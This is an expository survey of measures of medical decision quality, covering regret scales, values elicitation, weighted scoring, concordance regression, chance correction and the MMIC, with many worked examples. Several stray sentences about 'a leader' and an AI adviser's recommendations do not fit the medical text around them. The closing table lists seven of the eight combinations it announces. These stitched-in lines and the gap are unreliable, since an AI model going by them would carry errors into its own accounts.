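Some researchers ask people after a decision whether they regret it. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey, uses regret as a stand-in for the quality of the decision-making process. The usual questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale, has five statements: that the decision was right, that the person regrets it, that they would make the same choice again, that the choice did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Researchers reverse the scores for the two negative statements, convert each answer to a scale from 0 to 100, and average the results.

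Becerra-Perez and colleagues classed 43% of their patients as having no regret, 45% as having mild regret and 12% as having moderate or strong regret. The mild group, with scores from 5 to 25, may include people who regret nothing, because a patient who agrees with the three positive statements and disagrees with the two negative ones, but never strongly, scores 25.

Regret also depends partly on the outcome. A patient left in pain after a knee replacement is more likely to say that the choice harmed her, even if she had good reasons for it. Researchers therefore distinguish between regret about the outcome, the option chosen and the decision process, but the five statements combine into a single score. Low regret can be just as misleading, because it may rest on a false belief about what would have happened otherwise. A leader who never learns how the rejected plan would have performed has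 little basis for regretting the one the AI recommended.

Satisfaction questionnaires also depend on the chooser's own impression. The Satisfaction with Decision Scale has six statements, which people answer consistently (alpha = 0.86). In one, patients say whether they are satisfied that they are adequately informed about the issues important to their decision. A patient whose surgeon had described only the benefits of an operation could sincerely agree with that statement.

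## Finding out what the chooser values

To check whether a choice fits a person's values, researchers need a record of those values, because a person can feel clear about what matters without having stated it. They get this record by elicitation, which means asking questions to find out what matters to someone and how much. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) describes 13 kinds of exercise, from listing pros and cons to choosing between imaginary treatments. Decision aids include these exercises to help patients think, and researchers use many of the same ones to measure what patients want. Different exercises can give different answers for the same person.

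### Ratings, rankings and attitude scales

In the hip and knee DQI, the patient rates each of seven goals from 0 ("not at all important") to 10 ("extremely important"). The goals are relieving pain, not being limited in what one can do, and avoiding surgery, a long recovery, costs, prescription medicine and over-the-counter medicine.

These ratings pick up real differences. In the survey by Sepucha and colleagues, patients who had surgery rated "avoid surgery" 3.9 on average, and those who did not rated it 6.7. But Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* that ratings require no trade-offs, so a patient can call everything equally important. In Sepucha's survey, 71% of patients gave pain relief 10 out of 10, and 77% gave 10 to not being limited. This crowding at the top of a scale, called a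 ceiling effect, hides any differences among the people who gave a 10.

The same patients also picked their three most important goals, and these choices distinguished those who had surgery from those who did not better than ratings on the 0 to 10 scale did. Both groups rated avoiding a long recovery similarly, with averages of 7.5 for surgical patients and 8.1 for the others, but only 28% of surgical patients put it in their top three, compared with 59% of the others.

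The patients who retook the knowledge test also repeated these ratings. The intraclass correlation was 0.81 for relieving pain and between 0.72 and 0.80 for five other goals. For avoiding a long recovery it was 0.55, below the target of 0.7. These figures may be too high for patients who are still deciding, since the people surveyed had had time to settle their views.

Ranking prevents ties between goals but does not show how much more one goal matters than another. A patient who cares far more about pain than about recovery time gives the same ranking as one who cares slightly more. People also find the middle of a list hard to order. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026), 101 people ranked ten life values, such as tradition and achievement, twice in one short session. The value in first place changed for 54% of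 them and the value in sixth place for 81%, partly because a third of the participants saw the values described in different words the second time.

Best–worst scaling avoids the difficult middle. The person sees a few goals at a time and picks the most and the least important, then does the same with other small sets. The score for each goal is

(times picked as most important − times picked as least important) ÷ times shown

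If a goal appears six times and the patient makes it the top pick four times and the bottom pick once, it scores (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. Liang and colleagues found best–worst scaling more repeatable than ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.69 between the two sittings for best–worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking. However, best–worst scaling took 8.6 minutes, compared with 4.6 for ranking.

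Another method is to give the patient 100 points to divide among her goals. She can then give one goal more points only by taking them from another. The points show how she ranks her goals and how much more she values one than the next.

An attitude scale measures how favourably a person sees an option, but not the goals behind that view. A patient might mark on seven-point lines whether a knee replacement would be good or bad for her, and whether it would be beneficial or harmful. Her marks add up to a single score, which does not show her reasons. One patient may score high because she can no longer bear the pain, and another because her sister's operation went well.

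### Trade-off tasks

In a discrete choice experiment, the patient chooses repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in several features, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced her choices. Conjoint analysis is a family of similar methods for inferring the value of each feature from judgments of whole options.

*Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* (Umar, Litaker and colleagues, 2012) uses a version for psoriasis, a skin disease. Each patient makes 12 choices. In one, option A is an hour of treatment at home twice a day, with an 80% chance of a significant improvement. Option B requires three weeks in hospital but raises the chance to almost 100%.

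Software turns the choices into a preference score for each feature. For the imaginary patient in the paper, tablets score 10, creams −74, treatment at home 17 and a hospital stay −34. Adding the scores shows how she would trade one feature against another. Tablets in hospital total −24 (10 − 34) and creams at home total −57 (−74 + 17), so she would rather go into hospital for tablets than use creams at home. Separate ratings of "avoid creams" and "avoid hospital" would not show this trade-off as directly.

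The scores are less precise than they look. The psoriasis study describes treatments by 11 features with four levels each, so each patient's 44 scores come from 12 choices, and the software extrapolates to combinations the patient never saw.

Health economists use two other trade-off tasks to value a state of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). In a time trade-off, a patient who finds ten years with her bad knee as good as eight years in perfect health values life with that knee at 0.8. In a standard gamble, she states the highest risk of immediate death she would accept for a chance of perfect health. If that risk is 5%, the value is 0.95. The two values can differ even if she makes no mistake, because the gamble also reflects how she feels about risk.

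Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, had 123 people, most of them highly educated, try five methods of expressing which treatment they preferred for an imaginary disease. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each method let them do this. A series of choices between treatments that differed in just two features scored highest (4.0), followed by the standard gamble (3.6), the time trade-off (3.5), dividing 100 points (3.3) and best–worst scaling (3.1). These ratings show which methods people like, not which are accurate. The test also put best–worst scaling at a disadvantage, because the treatments had only three features, and picking the best and worst of three only ranks them.

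### Multicriteria decision analysis

Multicriteria decision analysis also calculates which option suits the person's values. Each goal has a weight, and each option has a score for how well it serves each goal. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of the matching goal.

Suppose a knee patient rates relieving pain 10, avoiding surgery 6 and avoiding a long recovery 4. The ratings add up to 20, so dividing each by 20 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The option scores in the table, from 0 to 10, are invented for the example.

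| Goal | Weight | Surgery: score | Surgery: weight × score | Exercise: score | Exercise: weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Avoid surgery | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Avoid a long recovery | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 5.1 | | 6.8 |

Exercise wins, even though pain relief is her most important goal and surgery relieves pain better.

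Suppose the same patient instead divides 100 points among the goals, giving them 70, 20 and 10. The order of importance is unchanged, but surgery now scores higher, with 6.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 6.6 against 2.8 + 2.0 + 0.9 = 5.7 for exercise. People who rate goals one at a time tend to give several of them high marks, so their weights end up closer together than when they divide a fixed number of points. We can't tell from the arithmetic which set of weights reflects what she values.

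The option scores matter as much as the weights. If someone gave exercise a 6 instead of a 4 for pain relief, its total with the 70-20-10 weights would rise to 7.1, and it would win again. So an AI adviser that scored a leader's plans could determine the result even if the leader's weights were recorded perfectly.

The list of goals can also distort the result. Witteman and colleagues warn that methods with a fixed list may not let people add what matters to them, such as a gardener's wish to kneel. Listed goals can also overlap. If the knee patient wants to avoid surgery mainly because of the long recovery, the same concern counts twice in the table.

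Some decision aids do this arithmetic for the patient. *Optimizing risk‐reducing surgery and aspirin decision aids for Lynch syndrome carriers* describes one for people with an inherited condition that raises their risk of cancer. Patients rate how much various factors matter to them in deciding about a hysterectomy or daily aspirin, and an algorithm summarizes how sure they seem to be.

### Whether the exercises improve choices

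Witteman and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of 43 explicit values clarification methods, meaning exercises the patient does, such as a worksheet or a structured conversation. Patients in the comparison groups did no such exercise, though some received a description of the options or encouragement to think about what mattered.

Eleven trials measured the share of people whose choices went against their stated values. The exercises reduced that share by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). In the 14 trials with complete data on decisional conflict, the exercises lowered it by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect.

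Multicriteria methods did best at producing choices that matched people's stated values. Methods that forced people to make trade-offs did not do significantly better than methods without forced trade-offs, which is surprising given the criticism of simple ratings.

The success of multicriteria methods may be partly circular, as Witteman and colleagues acknowledge. These methods often show people which option their answers favour. If a program shows a patient that her ratings favour exercise and she then chooses exercise, her choice will match her ratings whether the program helped her see what she wanted or she simply followed its suggestion.

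Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 43 trials used hypothetical decisions. These trials heavily influenced the main results, though the researchers found no difference between real and hypothetical settings. Some trials also did not test what participants knew, so a better match with their stated values was not always a better match with informed values.

A later experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues also had mixed results. They asked 282 people with a history of other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Before choosing, one group ranked six features of treatment, another did a conjoint exercise with 12 pairs of treatments, and a control group did neither. Decisional conflict did not differ significantly between the groups, but the odds of making a choice that matched stated values were about 2.4 times as high in the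 conjoint group as in the control group.

That second result is weak evidence. The researchers had not planned to measure the match, and they inferred people's values from conjoint scores in one group and from rankings in the others. The conjoint exercise also closely resembled the final decision. In each of its 12 pairs, the treatment on the left represented radiotherapy and the one on the right represented surgery, although participants did not see the labels. We would therefore expect people's answers in the exercise to agree with their final choice.

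The exercise also seems to have changed what people wanted. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average preference was 6.3 in the control group and 5.0 in the conjoint group. This is a shift toward surgery, although the paper's text describes it as a shift toward radiotherapy.

### How the method changes the answer

A 2013 trial led by Michael Pignone tested whether the way people are asked about their values affects their answers. It concerned PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer that at best slightly reduces deaths from the disease and leads to more biopsies, more unnecessary diagnoses and more treatment that can cause impotence or incontinence. The researchers randomly assigned 911 American and Australian men to one of three exercises (Howard, Brenner and colleagues, 2013, *A comparison of US and Australian men's values and preferences*). All three covered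 the same four features: the chances of being diagnosed, of dying from prostate cancer, of needing a biopsy, and of impotence or incontinence. One group read a balance sheet, another rated and ranked the features, and the third did a discrete choice experiment.

All the men then said which feature mattered most to them. They also chose between two unnamed options, one with the features of screening and one with the features of no screening. Finally, they said whether they intended to have a PSA test. The table gives the percentages.

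| Answer | Balance sheet | Rating and ranking | Discrete choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of dying matters most | 35.1 | 54.4 | 32.5 |
| Prefers the unnamed option that resembles screening | 43.7 | 34.2 | 20.2 |
| Intends to have a PSA test | 77.1 | 76.8 | 73.5 |

The men were randomly assigned to the exercises, so the exercises very probably caused the large differences in the first two rows. UNC Lineberger's *Prostate specific antigen screening values and techniques shape decisions* (2013) likewise reports that the format of the information influenced the men's decision-making. A study that compared choices with stated values could therefore reach different conclusions about similar men depending on the exercise it used.

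The answers were also inconsistent. The main reason to be screened is to lower the chance of dying, and men who rated and ranked the features were the most likely to say that this chance mattered most. Yet they were less likely than the balance-sheet group to prefer the option that resembled screening.

The exercises had little effect on whether men intended to have the test. Many may have already decided, since 42% had been tested in the past year. Howard and colleagues suggest that men may not have known what the test does, or may have seen benefits in it beyond the four listed features. The trial did not measure the men's knowledge or track what they did afterwards, so it cannot show whether these explanations are right.

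Asking what is "most important" also does not show whether a person wants more or less of it. Screening raises the chance of diagnosis, yet 33% of men who preferred the option resembling screening said that this chance mattered most, compared with 28% of the other men. Howard and colleagues take this as a sign that men did not see extra diagnoses as a harm.

### Preferences that people build as they answer

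Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, explains results like these by arguing that people often build a preference while answering a question about it, instead of reporting one they already had. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals. In the classic case, people compare a bet that will probably win a small sum with one that has a small chance of winning a large sum. Many choose the safer bet but, when asked to price each one, put a higher price on the riskier bet. If they had a fixed preference, both questions should reveal the same order.

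*The Construction of Preference*, a later book by Lichtenstein and Slovic, adds that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. Exercises and advice both provide such cues. An exercise can do so, for example, by making one feature easy to compare.

Making a decision can change a person's preferences. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were deciding, then returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon concludes that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. If so, a patient who rates her goals just after choosing surgery may favor surgery more in her ratings than she would have an hour earlier. Her ratings would then match her choice partly because making the choice had changed them.

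### The case for stable values

The opposing view is that people have settled preferences, which different methods reveal more or less clearly. Liang and colleagues describe both views, and some of their results support this one. When 148 people both ranked the ten life values and judged them by best–worst scaling, the two orders largely agreed, with an average tau of 0.75 when the wording stayed the same. When separate groups used one method each, the five most important values were in the same order on average. The researchers chose life values because earlier research had found that such values usually take years to change.

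Participants did the two tasks minutes apart, so some of the agreement may come from remembering their answers. Agreement fell to 0.36 when the wording changed, for instance from "benevolence" to "helpful, honest, forgiving". Some people may have understood the two descriptions as different values, which would explain the fall even if what they cared about hadn't changed.

Each view is probably right about some preferences. Simon's finding that preferences return to their earlier level suggests that people have some stable preferences to return to. Patients' ratings of how much they wanted to avoid surgery were also stable over about a month, with a correlation of 0.80. Broad and familiar values are more likely to be stable than answers to an unfamiliar trade-off, such as how much pain relief would justify a 4% risk of a serious complication. Similarly, a leader may have had firm views about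 layoffs for decades but no ready answer to how many jobs would have to be saved to justify delaying a product by a year.

Comparing the results of two methods is one way to find out how settled a person's values are. Howard and colleagues also want researchers to study what happens when people see the results of a values-clarification method, especially when those results conflict with the choice they say they prefer. If the knee patient saw that her ratings favoured exercise and her points favoured surgery, she could think about how much more pain relief matters to her than avoiding an operation. With only one of the two methods, neither she nor her surgeon would have known that she hadn't settled this.

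## Calculating the match between values and choice

Most measures of values-choice concordance involve three steps, according to Sepucha and colleagues. Researchers find out the patient's goals or preferred treatment, identify the option chosen or carried out, and calculate how well the two match. The last step has no standard method, and a patient who counts as matched under one formula can count as mismatched under another.

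Some researchers skip the calculation and ask patients how closely their treatment followed their wishes. Chua, Berler and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, found questions of this kind among 44 measures used with older or seriously ill patients, and note that the field still has no accepted standard for checking such measures. The answers have the same weakness as the Decisional Conflict Scale because they depend on the patient's own impression of the match.

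### Matching the option people say they prefer

The simplest calculation uses the option each person says they prefer:

concordance = people who received the option they preferred ÷ people who stated a preference × 100

Suppose that, of 100 knee patients, 50 say they prefer surgery, 30 say they prefer exercise and 20 are unsure. If 40 of those who prefer surgery have it, and 24 of those who prefer exercise keep to it, 64 patients get what they wanted. Concordance is 64 out of the 80 patients who stated a preference, or 80%. If the researchers count the unsure patients as mismatched instead of leaving them out, concordance falls to 64%.

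This method easily detects when a surgeon operates on patients who said they preferred not to have surgery. But it cannot show whether a patient's stated preference fits her goals. If a surgeon talks her into wanting surgery before anyone asks what she prefers, she will count as matched even if she cares most about avoiding an operation.

### Matching the option that a weighted score or rule favours

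Weighted scoring, as in multicriteria decision analysis, starts from the patient's goals and gives each option a total. Her choice counts as a match if it has the highest total. When the knee patient in the earlier example rated her goals one at a time, exercise had a higher total than surgery, so choosing surgery would count as a mismatch. When she divided 100 points among the same goals, surgery had the higher total, so choosing it would count as a match.

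A yes-or-no verdict also ignores how far an option falls short. In the psoriasis example from Umar and colleagues, whose measure compares patients' preferences with their doctors' recommendations, the patient's scores add up to 27 for tablets at home, −24 for tablets in hospital, −57 for creams at home and −108 for creams in hospital. Everything except tablets at home would count as a mismatch. A graded measure could place each option on a line from the worst to the best:

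(option's total − worst total) ÷ (best total − worst total)

Tablets in hospital would then score 84 ÷ 135 = 62%, and creams at home 51 ÷ 135 = 38%. When a leader is choosing among several acceptable plans, a graded score would often be more informative than a test that only one plan can pass.

van Til, Peay and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, found that 11 of 50 studies compared the option predicted from patients' answers with the one they intended to choose or did choose. The studies made the comparison in different ways. In one of them, by O'Connor and colleagues, the match improved after a rating exercise that did not show patients which option their ratings favoured. Those patients cannot simply have been following the exercise's suggestion.

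Researchers can also set a rule in advance for which treatments match which values. In *Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions*, Pozzar, Xiong and colleagues (2022) asked 224 men before a consultation how much the risks of bladder, bowel and sexual problems influenced their decision. If none of these had "a lot of influence", any treatment counted as a match. If only bowel problems were that influential, surgery or active surveillance (regular checks instead of immediate treatment) counted. If bladder or sexual problems were, only surveillance counted. By this rule, 137 men (61%) received a matching treatment.

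Recording the men's concerns before the consultation and setting the rule without looking at their choices are both strengths. But the rule always counts surveillance as a match, so a clinic that put every man on surveillance would score 100%, whatever the men wanted. All 85 men who had surveillance counted as matched, compared with 52 of the 139 who had surgery or radiation. The rule also leaves out survival, although 75% of the men said their life expectancy had a lot of influence. A man who knowingly accepted the risk of incontinence for a better chance of a long life would count as mismatched. Pozzar and colleagues acknowledge that side effects may not be some patients' main concern.

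### Predicting the choice from the goals

The Decision Quality Instruments use a method that Barry and colleagues applied to prostate treatment in 1995. It relies on logistic regression, a statistical technique that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a patient has surgery, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of surgery. Each x is something known about the patient, such as her rating of a goal from 0 to 10. Each b is a weight, which the software calculates so that the predictions fit the treatments patients had as closely as possible.

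Every patient then has a predicted probability of surgery. If it is above 0.5, her answers count as favouring surgery, and if it is 0.5 or lower, they count as favouring non-surgical treatment. The score for the whole group is

concordance = (patients above 0.5 who had surgery + patients at or below 0.5 who did not) ÷ all patients × 100

Sepucha and colleagues applied this to the 382 people in their hip and knee survey, of whom 235 had had surgery and 147 had not. The treatment matched the prediction for 73% of all respondents.

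Two goals predicted surgery after adjustment for the other factors. Each extra point of importance for "not be limited in what you can do" multiplied the odds of surgery by 1.58, and each extra point for "avoid surgery" multiplied them by 0.81. These multipliers, called odds ratios, are above 1 when people who care more about the goal are more likely to have surgery and below 1 when they are less likely.

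Suppose a patient rates avoiding surgery 4 and has a 0.70 predicted probability of having surgery, or odds of 2.33. Another patient gives the same answers except that she rates avoiding surgery 9. Her odds are 2.33 × 0.81⁵ = 0.81, so her probability is 0.45. If both have surgery, only the first counts as matched.

A goal can matter a lot to patients and still add little to the score. Pain relief was among the top three goals for 97% of the surgical patients and 78% of the others. Its odds ratio was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.48), so the data do not clearly show that pain relief helped predict treatment after accounting for the other answers. The regression gives more weight to goals that distinguish patients who had surgery from those who did not, and a goal that almost everyone shares does little to distinguish them.

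### How often researchers use each method

Sprosen and colleagues give figures from three reviews that looked only at concordance. The two most recent, both from 2015, are by Winn and colleagues and by Munro, Stacey and colleagues (*Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values*). The table shows the percentage of studies that used each method. The "match" can be with a preference that patients stated or one that researchers calculated.

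| Review | Match | Regression | Other or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepucha and Ozanne (2010), 49 studies | 49 | 44 | 1 |
| Winn and colleagues, 61 studies | 49 | 33 | 18 |
| Munro and colleagues, 18 trials | 6 | 17 | 77 |

The third row differs because it covers only randomized trials of decision aids. Eight of those 18 trials used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC), which combines knowledge, attitude and uptake into one result. The pattern was similar in the 13 trials that Sepucha and colleagues found in an overlapping set. Six used the MMIC, two used a direct match and two used a regression. Another trial compared how worried screened and unscreened men were about dying of prostate cancer.

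The assessments in these reviews also differ in what they count as the choice. In the 2010 review, 80% used the treatment or test people had undergone, whereas in the review by Munro and colleagues 72% used the one they said they preferred or intended to have. The trials in the Munro review reported concordance rates from 12% to 67% among patients who had no decision aid. Because the patients, decisions and formulas all varied, it is unclear how much of that range reflects how well people chose.

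### Correcting for chance

A score of 73% sounds high, but some patients would match even if their goals had nothing to do with their treatment. Among the surgical patients in the hip and knee survey, 18% had answers that favoured non-surgical treatment. Among the non-surgical patients, 41% had answers that favoured surgery. These percentages give approximate numbers for each combination:

| | Had surgery | Did not have surgery | Total |
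|---|---|---|---|
| Answers favour surgery | 193 | 60 | 253 |
| Answers favour non-surgical treatment | 42 | 87 | 129 |
| Total | 235 | 147 | 382 |

If predictions and treatments were unrelated, the share of patients who matched would be

(253 ÷ 382 × 235 ÷ 382) + (129 ÷ 382 × 147 ÷ 382) = 0.54

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement a score covers:

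kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.73 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.42

(The calculation uses unrounded figures.) The goals and other factors therefore move the score a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A cruder comparison gives the same impression, since guessing that every patient wanted surgery, without using the questionnaires, would be right for 62% of them.

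The breast cancer surgery instrument scored higher. Sepucha and colleagues report that 89% of women had the operation the regression predicted. The choice was between mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and is followed by radiation. Since 272 of the 383 women had a lumpectomy, guessing lumpectomy for everyone would be right 71% of the time. The regression correctly predicted 82% of mastectomies and 93% of lumpectomies, which puts agreement by chance at about 59% and kappa at about 0.75. The high score is therefore not due only to lumpectomy being more common.

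The 89% score may be partly due to the questions. The goals that best predicted mastectomy included keeping the breast and removing it for peace of mind, which come close to naming the two operations. Women who had a mastectomy rated removing the breast 9.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for women who had a lumpectomy. They gave these ratings about two and a half years after the decision, when many would have come to see their operation as what they had wanted. The score therefore comes closer to measuring whether women got the treatment they preferred than whether the treatment served some deeper goal. The hip and knee instrument has one similar question, about avoiding surgery, which was also one of its two significant goals.

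### When the prediction does not depend on goals

A third instrument, for chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer, scored 78%. Lee, Wetschler and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring decision quality*, calculated this for 232 women with stage I cancer, for most of whom guidelines leave the decision open. But none of the women's goals was meaningfully linked to whether they had chemotherapy. The link with convenience was statistically significant, but its odds ratio was only 1.03. The predictions came almost entirely from age and whether the tumour had hormone receptors. Women whose tumours lacked them had about 14 times the odds of having chemotherapy.

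Correcting for chance does not reveal this problem. Kappa for the chemotherapy score is 0.47, slightly higher than for hips and knees:

| Instrument | Score (%) | Always guessing the commoner treatment (%) | Agreement by chance (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip and knee | 73 | 62 | 54 | 0.42 |
| Breast surgery | 89 | 71 | 59 | About 0.75 |
| Chemotherapy | 78 | 64 | 57 | 0.47 |

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. Doctors may have decided on clinical grounds with little regard for what the women wanted, which would fit the finding that only 43% of all the patients surveyed remembered a doctor asking whether they wanted chemotherapy. Or the questions may have missed the goals that mattered. About 80% of patients gave the highest possible rating to living as long as possible and 88% to lowering the chance of the cancer coming back, so these ratings could hardly distinguish one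 woman from another. The researchers conclude that the instrument has limited ability to measure concordance, which is not apparent from the 78% figure alone.

The hip and knee score has a milder form of the same problem. Its regression includes age, sex, education and which joint is affected, and having a bad knee instead of a bad hip multiplies the odds of surgery by 0.35. If a hip patient has a predicted probability of surgery of 0.60, a knee patient of the same age, sex and education who gives the same ratings has a probability of 0.34. If both have surgery, only the hip patient's treatment counts as matching her goals, although their goals are identical.

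One fix would be to run the regression twice, once with only the clinical and personal facts and once with the goals added, and report how much the goals improve the predictions. For chemotherapy the improvement would probably be close to zero.

### One set of weights for everyone

The regression also assumes that all patients trade their goals off at the same rate. In the hip and knee results, for the group as a whole, one extra point for not being limited raises the odds of surgery about as much as 2.2 fewer points for avoiding surgery. Two patients may both rate not being limited 10 and avoiding surgery 7, yet one would accept an operation to walk freely again and the other would not. If each does what she prefers, the regression must count one as mismatched, because it makes the same prediction for both. A weighted score based on each person's own trade-offs would avoid this.

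Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may weigh the goals differently from the group. In the paper on breast surgery, they write that the score "reflects how well the model fits the observed data" and should be interpreted at the group level. The score is therefore unsuitable for telling a particular patient or leader that a decision went against their values.

Another problem with the 0.5 cut-off is that it counts a patient with a probability of 0.51 as favouring surgery just as much as one with 0.99. In the hip and knee survey, patients who said they were unsure of their preference had an average probability of 0.59, so a typical unsure patient would count as matched if she had surgery and mismatched if she did not.

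The cut-off also tends to produce more mismatches among people who chose the less common option. When most patients in a group have surgery, a patient needs unusually strong reasons against it before her predicted probability falls to 0.5. The less common option had the higher mismatch rate in all three comparisons: 41% for patients who did not have a joint replacement and 18% for those who did, 18% for mastectomy and 7% for lumpectomy, and 49% for women who had chemotherapy and 7% for those who did not. Sepucha and colleagues suggest that many of the 41% appeared to prefer surgery and might have it later. Some probably did prefer it, but the method would produce a gap in this direction even if both groups had chosen equally well.

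### How an adviser can reverse people's values and still score 90%

The most serious weakness is that the regression's standard for a match comes from the same choices it is then used to assess. It measures how well people's values predict their choices, not whether the choices serve those values.

Suppose 100 knee patients rate the importance of avoiding surgery, and half rate it 9 and half rate it 2. An adviser recommends surgery to those who rated it 9 and exercise to those who rated it 2, and 90 patients follow the advice.

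| Importance of avoiding surgery | Had surgery | Did not have surgery | Predicted probability of surgery | Counted as matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 5 | 0.9 | 45 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 0.1 | 45 |

The regression that best fits these choices is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −3.45 + 0.63 × importance of avoiding surgery

The model predicts surgery for the people who most want to avoid it. Most of them had surgery, so the concordance score is 90%. Only the ten patients who ignored the adviser had the treatment that suited their goal. Kappa is 0.8, higher than for any of the three real instruments.

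In this group, the weight on avoiding surgery has the wrong sign. Each extra point of importance for avoiding surgery multiplies the odds of having surgery by 1.87, whereas in the real survey it multiplied them by 0.81. Readers would see from the odds ratio that something was badly wrong, but they would miss it if the report gave only the percentage.

The published instruments do not have this fault. Both significant odds ratios in the hip and knee survey are in the expected direction. For breast surgery, Sepucha and colleagues specified in advance which operation each goal should make more likely. For example, women who cared more about avoiding radiation should be more likely to have a mastectomy. Five of the six goals distinguished the two groups in the expected direction.

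An adviser could also steer patients by recommending surgery to everyone. If 95 of the 100 patients agreed, regardless of their ratings, the regression would predict surgery for all 100 and score 95%. Correcting for chance does help here, because kappa would be zero. If the adviser instead recommended surgery to everyone over 65 and exercise to everyone younger, and the regression included age, both the score and kappa could be high without any goal having a reversed sign. Only comparing this regression with one that left out the goals would reveal the steering, as it would for chemotherapy.

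Checking predictions on patients whose choices did not help set the weights is good statistical practice, but it does not solve the problem if those patients had the same adviser. The check guards against an equation seeming more accurate than it is because it fits chance patterns in the data. That effect is probably small in the hip and knee survey, which had 382 patients and 11 factors. In the made-up group, an equation fitted to half the patients would predict the other half's choices well, because the adviser reversed everyone's values in the same way.

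A better safeguard is to estimate the weights from other patients, who decided after receiving balanced information and no recommendation, and then apply those weights unchanged to the group being judged. If the reference group's weights pointed the expected way, the 90 patients who followed the adviser in the example would count as mismatched and the score would fall to 10%. One intended use of these instruments is to compare how well hospitals fit treatments to patients' goals. If each hospital fitted its own regression, a hospital that consistently gave treatments opposed to its patients' goals could outscore one that mostly respected them. A shared equation would prevent that, but only if the patients behind it had chosen by their own values. If surgeons everywhere favored operating, the shared weights would make that preference part of the standard.

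### Evidence in the score's favour

The predictions appear to reflect something patients care about. In the hip and knee survey, the average predicted probability of surgery was 0.74 for patients who said they preferred surgery, 0.59 for those who were unsure and 0.40 for those who preferred other treatment. The researchers did not use these stated preferences to fit the regression. In a randomly chosen pair of one surgical and one non-surgical patient, the surgical patient would have the higher predicted probability about 81% of the time.

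The patients were recalling their goals about a year after deciding, and Sepucha and colleagues warn that these goals might have been different at the time, because preferences change with information and experience. Their trial of a decision aid surveyed patients who were still deciding, but too few chose non-surgical treatment to fit a regression, so the researchers call for a test of the score with patients at that stage.

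Some evidence of that kind exists for breast surgery. Collins and colleagues gave an earlier, shorter version of the questionnaire to newly diagnosed women who had watched a decision aid but had not yet seen their surgeon. The same three goals predicted treatment: keeping the breast, removing it for peace of mind and avoiding radiation. This makes it less likely that women in the later survey had simply adjusted their goals to fit the operation they received. It also shows that a record of a patient's goals made before the surgeon's advice can predict her eventual choice.

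As might also be expected, matched patients in the hip and knee survey felt better about their decisions. They rated their confidence in the decision 8.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.0 for mismatched patients, and 68% said they would definitely make the same decision again, compared with 52%.

The other two instruments showed no clear difference. In the breast surgery survey, average confidence was 9.1 in both groups. Of the matched women, 91% would have the same operation again, compared with 85% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Sepucha and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone was too satisfied for a difference to appear. In the chemotherapy survey, confidence averaged 8.4 for matched women and 8.2 for the rest, and regret was also similar, as one would expect from a score that hardly depended on the women's goals.

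Even the hip and knee result has another possible explanation. The mismatch rates imply that about 59% of the mismatched patients had not had surgery, compared with 31% of the matched ones, and the comparison did not adjust for treatment. If patients who still had a painful joint were less content with their decision than those who had it replaced, matched patients would be more content on average even if the match made no difference. Comparing matched and mismatched patients separately among those who had surgery and those who did not would help show whether the match made a difference.

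## Classifying a choice as informed, and what trials of decision aids found

A regression can only score a group, but researchers and hospitals often want to judge each person's choice. The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC) does this by combining what a person knows about a test, how she feels about having it and whether she has it. In the reviews of concordance led by Munro and Sepucha, trials of decision aids used the MMIC more than any other method, so the evidence that aids improve decisions depends heavily on how the MMIC works.

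### Eight combinations, two of them informed

*The multi-dimensional measure of informed choice* (Michie, Dormandy and Marteau, 2002) tested its measure (the MMIC) on 225 pregnant women who had screening for Down syndrome at two British hospitals. The MMIC consists of eight knowledge questions, four attitude ratings and a record of whether the woman had the test. She rates having the test as beneficial or harmful, important or unimportant, a good or a bad thing, and pleasant or unpleasant. Researchers then classify her knowledge as good or poor and her attitude as positive or negative, which gives eight combinations with the two possible actions.

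| Knowledge | Attitude | Had the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | Yes | Informed |
| Good | Negative | No | Informed |
| Good | Positive | No | Uninformed |
| Good | Negative | Yes | Uninformed |
| Poor | Positive | Yes | Uninformed |
| Poor | Negative | No | Uninformed |
| Poor | Positive | No | Uninformed |
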